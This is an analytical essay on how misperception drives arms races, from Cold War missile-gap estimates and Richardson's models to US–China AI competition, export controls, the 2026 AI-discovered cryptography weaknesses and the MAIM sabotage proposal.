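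Each country therefore overestimated the missile that most threatened it. The Americans forecast far too many ICBMs but too few of the missiles that faced Europe and Asia. One explanation is that analysts are most cautious where a mistake would most endanger their own country. The two sets of analysts may also have had different sources that are still secret. According to Reviews in History's *Defence Intelligence and the Cold War*, few documents survive to show how Britain's Joint Intelligence Bureau, which worked on missiles, reached its judgments.

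Britain cancelled Blue Streak, a planned missile based in underground silos, in April 1960, partly because of its high cost and partly because it overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. A committee under Sir Richard Powell, working from worst-case assumptions, had concluded that 300 to 400 Soviet missiles could destroy 95 percent of the Blue Streak force. The committee assumed that Soviet missiles were as accurate as Western ones, but the newer SS-4 turned out to be only half as accurate as it supposed. It did not exaggerate the number of missiles, since the Soviet Union had deployed 608 SS-4s by 1965. Albert Wohlstetter argued that exaggerating a threat can discourage a government from building a weapon, as it did here, though Britain then tried to buy an American missile, Skybolt, instead.

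### Arming without a mistake

Many scholars think arms races can happen without bias. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out that governments know things about themselves that others do not, and often have reasons to lie about them, so a rival cannot simply take their word. If a peaceful government and an aggressive one would make the same promise, the promise does not help a rival tell them apart. Charles Glaser added that a build-up can reasonably make a rival more suspicious, since a state with wider ambitions would be more willing to pay for one.

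In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), Andrew Kydd turned this into a theory of trust, which he defined as the belief that the other side would rather cooperate than take advantage of cooperation. In his model, each side decides whether to cooperate without knowing which of these its rival prefers. The invented numbers below show how a state that wants only security might rate the outcomes.

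| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State arms | 3 | 2 |

This state's best outcome is mutual restraint, and its worst is holding back while the rival arms. Let t be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4t on average, and arming is worth 3t + 2(1 − t), or t + 2. Holding back is better only when 4t is greater than t + 2, which means t must be above two thirds.

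If two such states face each other and each thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other is peaceful, both will arm, and each will end up with a payoff of 2 when it could have had 4. Neither has made an error, because each correctly thought the other was probably peaceful and still had good reason to protect itself.

In Kydd's theory, a state can overcome mistrust by sending a costly signal, an act that a hostile state would lose too much by imitating. He argued that Gorbachev's concessions in the late 1980s worked this way. He also thought that Western mistrust of the Soviet Union early in the Cold War was probably justified, and that rational states are more likely to reach true beliefs about each other than false ones.

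The two accounts differ over what happens after both sides arm. In the example, a peaceful rival and a hostile one would both have armed, so the rival's arming is not evidence either way, and a rational observer would still put the chance that the rival is peaceful at 60 percent. An observer who makes the error Jervis described does not see that his own side looks threatening. Suppose he thinks a peaceful rival would arm only one time in four, while a hostile one always would. He would then put the chance that the rival is peaceful at 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.40), or about 27 percent. His trust has fallen by more than half because of an act his own government provoked. A historian could look for this difference by checking secret records for signs that officials considered whether the rival was reacting to them. Garthoff found that American analysts almost never considered this.

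Private records can also show how sure officials were. In 1944, General Leslie Groves thought a German atomic bomb unlikely but would not rule it out, as a cautious official without good information might. Yuri Mozzhorin, by contrast, insisted that the Shuttle had a clear military goal, and uncertainty alone would not have made him so confident.

Another test for bias is how people respond to evidence against their beliefs. Yarhi-Milo argues that a rational observer should lose at least some confidence, but Vance and Weinberger apparently lost none. This doesn't prove they were biased, because an observer who starts out nearly certain will barely change his mind even if he reasons perfectly. The ideal test would compare two officials who began with identical beliefs and received identical information, but archives are unlikely to contain such a pair. Errors that depend on where an analyst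 works are better evidence of bias. The Air Force's forecasts stayed above the Army's and Navy's year after year, although all three had access to much the same evidence. Rational uncertainty would explain scattered errors, but not errors that lined up with budgets.

Uncertainty and bias are compatible explanations in most cases. Uncertainty explains why the United States started an atomic bomb program, and bias explains much of why its bomber and missile forecasts were so far off.

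### When threats work and when they backfire

Jervis's 1976 book, as summarized in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, contrasted two ways in which misperception leads to war. In the spiral model, states exaggerate each other's hostility and try to win by threats, which frighten the other side into resisting. In the deterrence model, an aggressor underestimates how willing others are to fight, so concessions encourage it. A government that misjudges its rival's intentions will choose the wrong policy, because firmness makes conflict more likely in the first case and helps prevent it in the second.

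Jervis did not think the whole Cold War was a spiral. In *Psychology and Security*, he wrote that more conciliation might have eased tension for a time, but that Soviet leaders would still have sought to expand their influence as long as the United States was capitalist. A mistake about one technology, such as the Shuttle, can therefore make a real conflict more expensive without having caused it.

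### How a small error grows

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, wrote the best-known mathematical model of an arms race. He proposed that a country arms faster when its rival has more weapons, slows down as its own weapons become a burden, and has some fixed grievance that makes it arm regardless. Misperception can enter as one extra term. If x and y are the two sides' weapons, then

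dx/dt = a(1 + e)y − mx + g

dy/dt = a(1 + e)x − my + g.

Here a measures how strongly each side reacts to the other, m is the burden of its own weapons and g is the grievance. The new term, e, is the fraction by which each side overestimates the other's weapons. If e is 0.2, each side believes the other has 120 missiles when it has 100.

The race levels off when neither side is adding weapons. Because the two sides are identical, x = y at that point, and each has g / (m − a(1 + e)). With a = 0.8 and m = 1, two sides that judge each other accurately level off at 5g each. If both overestimate by 20 percent, they level off at 25g each, five times as much.

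Each side responds to the other's response, which multiplies the error. With accurate estimates, an extra weapon on one side leads the other to add 0.8 of a weapon, which leads the first to add 0.64, and so on, until the total reaches 5. If each side overestimates the other's weapons by 20 percent, the additions shrink much more slowly (1, 0.96, 0.92, and so on), and the total reaches 25. At 25 percent, each weapon leads the other side to add a whole one, and the race never levels off.

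The table shows the weapons on each side if both start from zero.

| Overestimate | Final level | After 5 units of time | After 25 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5g | 3.2g | 5.0g |
| 20% | 25g | 4.5g | 15.8g |
| 25% | none | 5g | 25g |
| 50% | none | 8.6g | 737g |

Most of the harm from a moderate error comes late, so correcting the error early could prevent most of that harm. After 5 units of time, states that overestimate by 20 percent have only about 40 percent more weapons than states that estimate accurately.

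An error by one side is also enough to drive up both arsenals. If one side overestimates its rival's arsenal by 25 percent and the other is accurate, the mistaken side settles at 10g and the accurate one at 9g. The accurate side ends up with nearly twice as many weapons as it would have had if neither side had erred, because it is responding to weapons its rival has actually built. If only one side errs, the race has no stopping point once the error exceeds about 56 percent.

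Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and they should not be used to forecast anything. They reduce all weapons to one number and hold every reaction constant, so no government in them ever learns, runs out of money or gives up. They also leave out the possibility of a first strike, though a weapon that threatens a rival's silos will provoke it more than one that does not. In the equations, an error as large as the missile gap would lead to a runaway arms race, but the United States stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

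The model also doesn't match what happened after the correction. Once the error is gone, the states in Richardson's model move back toward 5g, but the United States kept adding missiles.

### Who wants the weapons?

Other scholars explain arms races mainly by domestic politics. They argue that armed services, weapons makers and the politicians who represent them want new weapons for their own reasons and use a foreign threat to justify them. President Eisenhower gave the idea its most famous name in January 1961, when he warned of the "unwarranted influence" of a military-industrial complex. In the early 1970s the political scientist James Kurth noticed that the government tended to give a large American aircraft or missile maker a new contract for a similar product as its current one was ending. He called this the follow-on imperative, and it implies that a contract nearing its end predicts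 a new order better than Soviet actions do.

The Soviet record fits this explanation at least as well, since Soviet ministries and design bureaus appear to have used the Strategic Defense Initiative to win money for their own projects. Officials can also use honest estimates selectively. The Arms Control Association article on the missile gap describes a 1999 American estimate that gave both what other countries "could" do and what they would most likely do, but put the worst case first. Among the estimate's opening points was a warning that Iran could test an ICBM in the second half of the next decade, which Iran did not do.

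This explanation does not cover every case. Eisenhower refused some of the Air Force's requests for bombers after photographs showed that the Soviets had few, so evidence about the threat did affect what Washington bought. The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb, before there was an atomic weapons industry to lobby for it.

The best test of whether fear alone drives a program is what happens when a government learns that the threat was smaller than it believed. Spending should then fall, unless interests at home keep the program going and officials find new reasons for it. The Manhattan Project continued after the German threat faded, MIRV went ahead after the agencies had agreed that the Tallinn missile was an anti-aircraft weapon, and the Minuteman force kept growing. Officials also had other military reasons to continue, so these cases do not prove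 that interests at home were decisive. But they suggest that false alarms matter more in starting programs than in sustaining them.

Interests can also help create the false alarm, as the Air Force's probably did in the 1950s, even if its officers were sincere. In that case, the e in the equations comes partly from domestic politics, and better photographs alone will not remove it.

### What statistical studies have found

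In 1981 Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward tested arms-race models, in which rivals react to each other's spending, on American, Soviet and Chinese military budgets. They found little support for these models, and models based on domestic politics and economics did better. In 1979 Miroslav Nincic and Cusack had linked American military spending to elections and to the government's wish to keep up demand in the economy.

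These results count against a simple version of Richardson's theory, but they do not rule out that rivals react to each other's arms. Military budgets change little from year to year, which hides a response that takes years to produce a weapon. Total spending also mixes missiles with soldiers' pay. Figures for Soviet spending are uncertain, and Western researchers relied heavily on Western intelligence estimates, which may contain the errors in question.

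Researchers have also studied whether arms races lead to war. Michael Wallace found in 1979 that 23 of 28 serious disputes between major powers that followed an arms race ended in war, compared with 3 of the 71 that did not follow one. Critics replied that he had counted the world wars many times, once for each pair of countries. When Paul Diehl reworked the data in 1983, only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and most of the wars had not followed a mutual build-up. Susan Sample found in 1997 that mutual build-ups did make escalation more likely, while nuclear weapons made it less likely.

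Even a firm link between arms races and war would not show that arms races cause wars, since countries that expect a war have good reason to arm for it. None of these studies measured what governments believed about each other, so they cannot show how many arms races began with a misreading. The evidence for that still comes from archival research on individual cases.

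## How could a frontier AI program be misread as a weapon?

In most of the Cold War cases, analysts had a few solid observations and filled in the rest with assumptions about what the rival wanted. An agency watching a frontier AI program today is in a similar position. A company trains a model by running tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips in a data center for weeks or months to produce a file of numbers called weights. The same file can help a student with homework, find a security flaw in a bank's software or sort an army's surveillance footage, so a satellite photograph of the data center does not show what the model is for.

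### What an outsider can see

| Sign | What an outsider can learn | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers and power supply | Roughly how many chips a site can run | Whether the chips train new models or serve customers |
| Chip purchases | The scale of the program | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Hiring | Which fields a company is moving into | Whether a new cryptographer will break codes or strengthen them |
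| Published papers and released models | What the company could do when it published | What stronger models it has kept back |
| Government contracts | That an army or spy agency is a customer | Most of what the customer does with the model |

Suppose an analyst works out from cooling equipment and substations that a site can draw one gigawatt, and that each chip, with its share of the other equipment, needs two kilowatts. The site then holds about 500,000 chips. The company might use all of them to train one model, or only a tenth of them, with the rest answering customers' questions. Its training methods might also be up to three times as efficient as the analyst assumes. These two unknowns alone make the highest estimate of how much training is going on thirty times the lowest. The numbers are invented, but American analysts faced a similar problem when they used the floor space of the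 Fili plant to forecast Soviet bomber numbers, although they at least knew that the plant built bombers.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that tests of what AI models can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore look at the same models and disagree about which country is ahead.

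Military AI is also hard to distinguish from commercial AI on the four attributes that Vaynman and Volpe use. A military customer can run the same weights as a commercial one, the same engineers can train models for both, and soldiers can use a model that runs on ordinary servers. Switching a model from one job to another may take only a new instruction. Specialized software, such as a program that steers a particular drone, is easier to recognize.

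### Old triggers in new forms

Soviet specialists became suspicious of the Space Shuttle when they calculated that it would not pay for itself. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, and many investors doubt that they will earn it back. A foreign analyst who shares those doubts could conclude that the real purpose is strategic. The Shuttle case suggests a more ordinary explanation, that people often fund projects on optimistic forecasts. Companies also spend because they fear losing to competitors, and governments may encourage them for prestige. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a study of the space race that emphasizes prestige and suggests parallels with the American and Chinese rivalry over AI.

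Military contracts would strengthen the suspicion. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These sums are small beside the billions the companies make or hope to make from civilian customers, but that might not reassure a cautious analyst, because the military benefits from research that those customers paid for.

Companies also restrict access to some capabilities. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). OpenAI sees this as a safety measure, but to a foreign government it can look like a country reserving a weapon for itself and its friends. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports this kind of worry in Beijing about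 a restricted Anthropic model.

Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missiles to hide Soviet weakness. American boasts about AI are aimed at several audiences. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches capable humans at most mental work. Company executives have a commercial reason to exaggerate, because they want to impress customers and future shareholders. But foreign governments may not distinguish the executives' words from official policy. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry itself responded when the head of Anthropic called for curbs on China's AI capabilities.

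The remaining trigger is defensive work that looks like preparation for attack. The resemblance is especially strong in computer security, because defenders and attackers both start by looking for the same flaws.

### The cryptography findings of 2026

Much of the internet's security depends on public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secrets using mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems that should be hard even for a large quantum computer. Governments and companies had planned to switch to it over several years.

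On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and breaks foreign ones, told operators of sensitive American systems to speed up their switch to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in use, and that these, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, were "a significant threat". On the same day the NSA and two other agencies said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", according to *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (YAC News, 2026).

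Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and warned that "American labs are not the only research labs".

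A foreign agency could interpret this in two ways. The benign interpretation is that the companies tested their models responsibly, found a dangerous flaw, told the authority best placed to organize a defense and kept the details from criminals. The hostile one is that America's code-breakers privately learned a way to read other countries' messages, and the public was warned only after they had used it or when they could no longer keep it quiet. The known facts fit both interpretations, and there is no public evidence that the NSA has used the findings against anyone.

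The warning is the best evidence for the benign interpretation, because an agency that wanted to keep reading foreign traffic would have reason to stay silent. Suppose an analyst starts by giving each interpretation a 50 percent chance, and thinks a government concerned with defense would issue such a warning nine times in ten, and one that wanted to exploit the flaw two times in ten. The warning should cut the chance of the hostile interpretation to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18 percent. The secrecy about methods should not change the estimate, because either government would keep them secret.

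The analyst has some reasons to discount the warning. An agency that had already recorded encrypted messages could still decrypt them after everyone else had switched. The Information had also reported two days earlier that OpenAI had paused potential breakthroughs in cryptography, so the news was coming out anyway. If a government bent on exploitation had a 50 percent chance of issuing the warning, the probability of the hostile reading falls only to about 36 percent.

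Other evidence would separate the two readings better.

| Evidence | If the aim was defense | If the aim was exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time between discovery and warning | Only as long as it took to coordinate | Much longer |
| Who learned which algorithms were weak | System operators and standards bodies in many countries | American agencies and close allies |
| Later research | Testing the replacement systems | Secret work on foreign systems |

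The companies said only that they had made the discoveries "in recent months", so an outsider cannot calculate the delay. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* (2026), a Reuters article published in The Jerusalem Post, cites unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request, and that Anthropic had done so since October. If they are right, the agency may have known of a problem more than a month before the public warning, though it might have asked for a pause before it knew of any particular flaw. The NSA disputed reports of a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

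The Reuters sources also said that the NSA was considering security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography at AI companies, and a rule that would let it see significant findings first. These measures could be meant to stop dangerous methods from spreading, but foreign analysts who noticed AI companies hiring people with clearances would have good reason to think that a weapons program had begun. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when", which an analyst could cite as evidence of either an effort to contain dangerous methods or a weapons program.

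The companies' earlier behavior slightly favors the benign reading. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature system, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 30 November the company also published research on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum systems. It withheld only the findings that affected systems already in use. China has shown the same openness about experimental systems. Chinese models helped find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in proposals for new Chinese standards, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), and researchers published the results. Publishing flaws in a system that nobody uses gives up little advantage,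 so it reveals little about what either country would do with a serious flaw.

A company could prove a capability without revealing the method. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that outsiders can easily check a complete attack, because it recovers real keys, while subtler speed-ups need formal proofs and human experts. A company with a complete attack could ask a foreign expert to choose a public key, then send back the matching secret key. The expert would then know that the attack works, but not how the company's government planned to use it.

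### How other countries reacted

The clearest official reaction came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

In China, two state newspapers treated the news as a technical problem. In *今日视点* ("Today's View", 2026), published in *Science and Technology Daily*, the journalist Hu Dingkun noticed that the American announcements referred to "companies" and "discoveries" in the plural. He inferred that other companies had made further findings, probably more dangerous than the ones Anthropic had published. The joint statement confirmed that there were other findings, from two companies. Hu analyzed the capability well from the outside and did not guess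 at American intentions.

*Global Times* interviewed several Chinese experts for *狼来了？* ("Crying Wolf?", 2026). One of them, Deng Xiuhao, a quantum researcher in Shenzhen, said that breaking a real system takes a proof that an attack exists, a program that can carry it out, and a demonstration on keys of the size used in practice. He knew of no public case in which AI had done all three. The experts recommended a faster switch to stronger encryption and did not accuse the United States of hostile intent. Zhou Lei, an executive at QuantumCTek, also recommended a quantum method of exchanging keys, which his company sells.

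The Russian state broadcaster Vesti (2026) quoted a telecommunications analyst, Eldar Murtazin, praising Russian cryptography. An earlier Vesti headline called protection from AI a pretext for new American security standards. These Chinese and Russian comments come from journalists and private experts, so they are weak evidence of what either country's intelligence services believe.

Even a careful analyst would have trouble interpreting the American messages. A reporter for the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), citing Reuters, noted that the NSA's two statements of 2 December differed in tone and that Reuters could not determine how they were related. Jervis warned against overrating a rival's coordination, and an official who does so might take the difference for deception. The statements may differ only because one agency wrote for operators of secret systems and a group of agencies wrote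 for the public.

### Where the comparison with the Cold War fails

AI has military uses, so a foreign analyst who suspects them is often right, unlike those who took the Shuttle for a bomber or the installation at Semipalatinsk for a beam weapon. The analyst is more likely to misjudge how powerful a model is, how soon an army could use it, or whether a government directs the company that built it.

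Private companies also lead the work, which makes some of it easier for rivals to observe. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public, which will require them to publish accounts and describe their main risks. Foreign agencies can read the companies' papers and, unless a company blocks them, pay to use its models and test them directly. American analysts had no comparable access to Soviet missiles. But a released model is poor evidence about an unreleased one. Private control also makes it harder to reassure rivals, because a government may not know everything its companies are doing, and the companies cannot promise how their government will act.

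Satellite photographs largely settled the missile gap because an ICBM needed a launch site that analysts could recognize. By contrast, a thief or an employee can copy a model's weights onto a few storage drives. The number of data centers limits how many copies a country can run at once but does not show how capable each copy is.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that AI has uses across the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and develops quickly outside government. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the cases differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Scholars tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, though it may include one in military applications.

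### Could alarm be the correct response?

Some writers argue that the first country to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, could dominate the world. Others worry about nuclear deterrence, and Rendall and colleagues list fears that advanced AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers or make a leak-proof missile defense possible. If a rival believes any of this and hears American leaders say they intend to win, its alarm is a response to their stated aims, not a misunderstanding of them. It would have reason to prepare even if it thought the danger unlikely, since being unprepared could be disastrous.

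The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other writers think that spying would soon erase any lead in AI. Rendall and colleagues answer that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make a government quicker to shoot in a crisis.

People can have good reason to fear a technology and still be wrong about a rival's progress on it. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, illustrates this with two well-meaning experts, Leo Szilard and Daniel Ellsberg, in his 2022 essay *Are you really in a race?*, which he wrote largely for people worried about AI. Szilard pressed for an American atomic bomb because he feared a German one. Ellsberg worked on nuclear war plans at RAND, where analysts believed in the missile gap, and learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union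 had only four ICBMs. Belfield argues that both men's communities helped speed up a dangerous technology to win races that their rivals had already decided not to enter.

He draws three lessons. Experts should check that a race exists before they call for a sprint, be wary when secrecy keeps them from checking, and not give up their influence to governments too easily. Szilard's record complicates the advice about secrecy, because he had also urged physicists to stop publishing their fission research. Hatz cites a study by Katja Grace that found Szilard's efforts to prevent a nuclear catastrophe had at best limited or ambiguous success. Hatz also cites others who conclude that spies defeated the Manhattan Project's secrecy, or that secrecy damages the trust that cooperation needs.

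Belfield chose two cases in which the fear proved wrong, so they cannot show how often such fears are wrong. More suspicion of the Soviet biological weapons program would have been justified. Szilard's fear was also reasonable at first. The checking Belfield recommends is easier in one respect now because American and Chinese companies both release models, but a released model does not show whether a government is racing toward superintelligence.

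### Sabotage on a mistaken belief

In the Cold War cases, governments usually responded to a misread threat by building weapons. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would respond more directly to a country's bid to dominate the world through AI, by sabotaging the project before it succeeded. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear balance in which each side can destroy the other in retaliation.

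The 2025 paper "Superintelligence Strategy" lists steps a country could take against a rival's AI project, from spying and covert interference with training to open cyberattacks on power plants and cooling systems, and finally physical attacks on data centers. It argues that the threat alone could stop any country from seeking dominance through AI. It also recommends building data centers far from cities and helping rivals tell dangerous projects from acceptable ones, because a mistake could have serious consequences.

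Under mutual assured destruction, a leader retaliates after an attack, but under MAIM a leader has to strike before a rival's project succeeds, when the evidence is weakest. A government that mistook a data center serving ordinary customers for one training a superintelligence could attack a harmless business. The attacked country, knowing it had done nothing to deserve this, could conclude that its rival wanted war.

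By the rule p > F / (F + M), sabotage therefore needs much stronger evidence than a defensive step. Suppose that ignoring a real bid for dominance would do 100 units of harm (M). If sabotaging a harmless project would do 50 units of harm (F), including any retaliation, the chance that the threat is real (p) has to exceed 33 percent. For a switch to stronger encryption, where F is 1, it has to exceed 1 percent.

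The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made a related objection in 2025. MAIM depends on each government seeing how close its rival is to superintelligence, but a government that watches chips and data centers could miss an advance in methods that requires few of them. It could also overestimate its rival's progress and sabotage a project that was no threat. Spying more aggressively to reduce these errors could look like preparation for sabotage.

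Hatz describes another proposal based on nuclear deterrence, in which Seth Baum and colleagues suggest that countries could coexist fairly peacefully by threatening to retaliate for attacks on essential AI infrastructure. Under that policy, a government that sabotaged a data center by mistake would have to expect retaliation.

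## Do the United States and China misread each other's AI programs?

American leaders say openly that they are competing with China to build the most capable AI, while Chinese leaders say they want to spread AI through their economy and manage its dangers together with other countries. Historians could check Cold War suspicions against once-secret estimates, but comparable records on AI will probably stay closed for decades. For now, the evidence is public statements, trade rules and the models that companies release. It shows what each government claims, and sometimes whether its actions match, but not what its intelligence analysts believe.

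### What Washington has announced

The most explicit official call for a race came in 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Rendall and colleagues quote the proposal's aim of "racing to and acquiring" the technology. Congress did not have to follow the advice, but the president soon used similar language in orders that agencies had to follow.

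On 23 January 2025 President Trump made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", in an order that CustomsMobile reprints. He gave officials 180 days to write an AI Action Plan, which they published in July as *Winning the Race*. In November 2025 he launched the Genesis Mission to build a research platform from federal agencies' scientific data. Its priorities include biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, according to Reuters' *Trump aims to boost AI innovation, build platform to harness government data*. Researchers in Shanghai called the mission a national mobilization in Fudan University's *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (2026). That description has some basis in Trump's own order, which compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

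Other steps were plainly military. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directing the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Later that month the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment that would have set up an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to study competition with China and develop countermeasures against rivals' military AI. Foreign analysts can read such a proposal, although it is weak evidence of policy.

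American companies talk the same way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri argues that companies and politicians use the Chinese threat as a reason to reject safety rules, which the companies would rather avoid anyway. The US Air Force had a similar interest in high estimates of the Soviet missile force. Such interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't show that the claims are false.

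A Chinese analyst who concludes that Washington wants to lead the world in AI, partly for military reasons, is therefore right. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the commission's advice, the companies' lobbying and the science program as parts of a single plan. Zhou Li (2026) avoided this mistake in a Chinese essay on AI and global governance. Zhou noted reports that American forces had used generative AI to select targets in Iran, and also that the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Zhou concluded that the US government was deeply divided over who should control AI.

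### Chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has since tightened the rules several times. The department said it wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese military systems. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had described a broader aim, saying the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

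The same chip can train a model for a hospital or for an air force, so an export control that slows the Chinese military also slows Chinese business. Chinese officials took the damage to business as the purpose of the controls. The Foreign Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony, and in March 2023 President Xi Jinping said that Western countries led by the United States were containing and suppressing China.

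Qing Yuan made the same complaint in a November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. Qing wrote that "certain countries" had split the global AI supply chain with repeated rounds of export controls, and blamed them for falling trust between the great powers and for the lack of progress on controlling military AI.

Sullivan's remark supports part of this reading, since a lead "as large as possible" is more than the military purpose requires. But a government set on holding back China's whole economy would hardly have relaxed the rules as often as Washington has. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which they take as a sign that the country has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

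In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the official Chinese magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná describes how the controls could lead to tighter controls. American restrictions encourage China to make its own chips and models, and China's progress then persuades Washington that it needs tighter restrictions. Paraná compares this to a security dilemma but leaves out the possibility that controls work. If they delay Chinese military AI by several years, American officials might decide that the delay is worth the extra Chinese effort.

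### Distillation and the size of the gap

In distillation, a developer sends a great many questions to a strong model and trains another model to produce similar answers. This can transfer much of the first model's skill for far less than it cost to create. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported.

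Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competing ones. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

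This disagreement affects how each government judges the other's capability. If the American official is right, Chinese companies can follow the leaders closely but would struggle to pass them, and blocking their access to American models would widen the gap. If the others are right, Washington is underestimating Chinese engineers, and blocking access would widen the gap much less. Test scores alone cannot settle the question, because a developer can distill a model and then improve it by other means.

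The gap itself is easier to measure. Abiri reports that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Zhou writes that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth among 189 models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka used the same company's scores to calculate that the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In October the research group Epoch AI had found a larger gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months.

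American officials who say that China is close behind therefore have much better evidence than those who announced a missile gap. But the measurements cover only released models, and the leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones. A three-month lag that hardly matters to a company choosing software for its customers could matter enormously to an official who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest.

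### Is China racing toward superintelligence?

Google's London laboratory DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and in May 2017 it beat China's leading player, Ke Jie. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment".

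Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese armed forces, found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that Chinese military writers took AlphaGo's success as a sign that AI could help commanders plan and make decisions in war. She also found that close study of American military projects had shaped their thinking. AlphaGo was a company's research project and could only play Go, so these writers supplied the military meaning themselves. But the Pentagon had been promoting autonomous weapons since 2014, so they were right that the American armed forces wanted AI.

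American officials and companies often cite the 2017 plan as proof of a race. The plan was ambitious and covered military as well as industrial uses, but a country can lead in robots, medical software and smart factories without trying to build superintelligence.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, makes the best-known case against the claim that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that this story "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They agree that China does not appear to be racing, at least in public, and see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race. They write that some Americans probably believe the story, that others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose, and that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies.

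Chinese policy gives this view some support. In August 2025 the government adopted an "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life, with targets of more than 70 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Chinese companies have also released many of their best models for anyone to download, which would be an odd choice for a state trying to gain a decisive secret lead. But these releases are better evidence about the companies' business plans than about what the government would do if a Chinese model took the lead, because a company that is behind gives up less by publishing and can win customers from more expensive American rivals.

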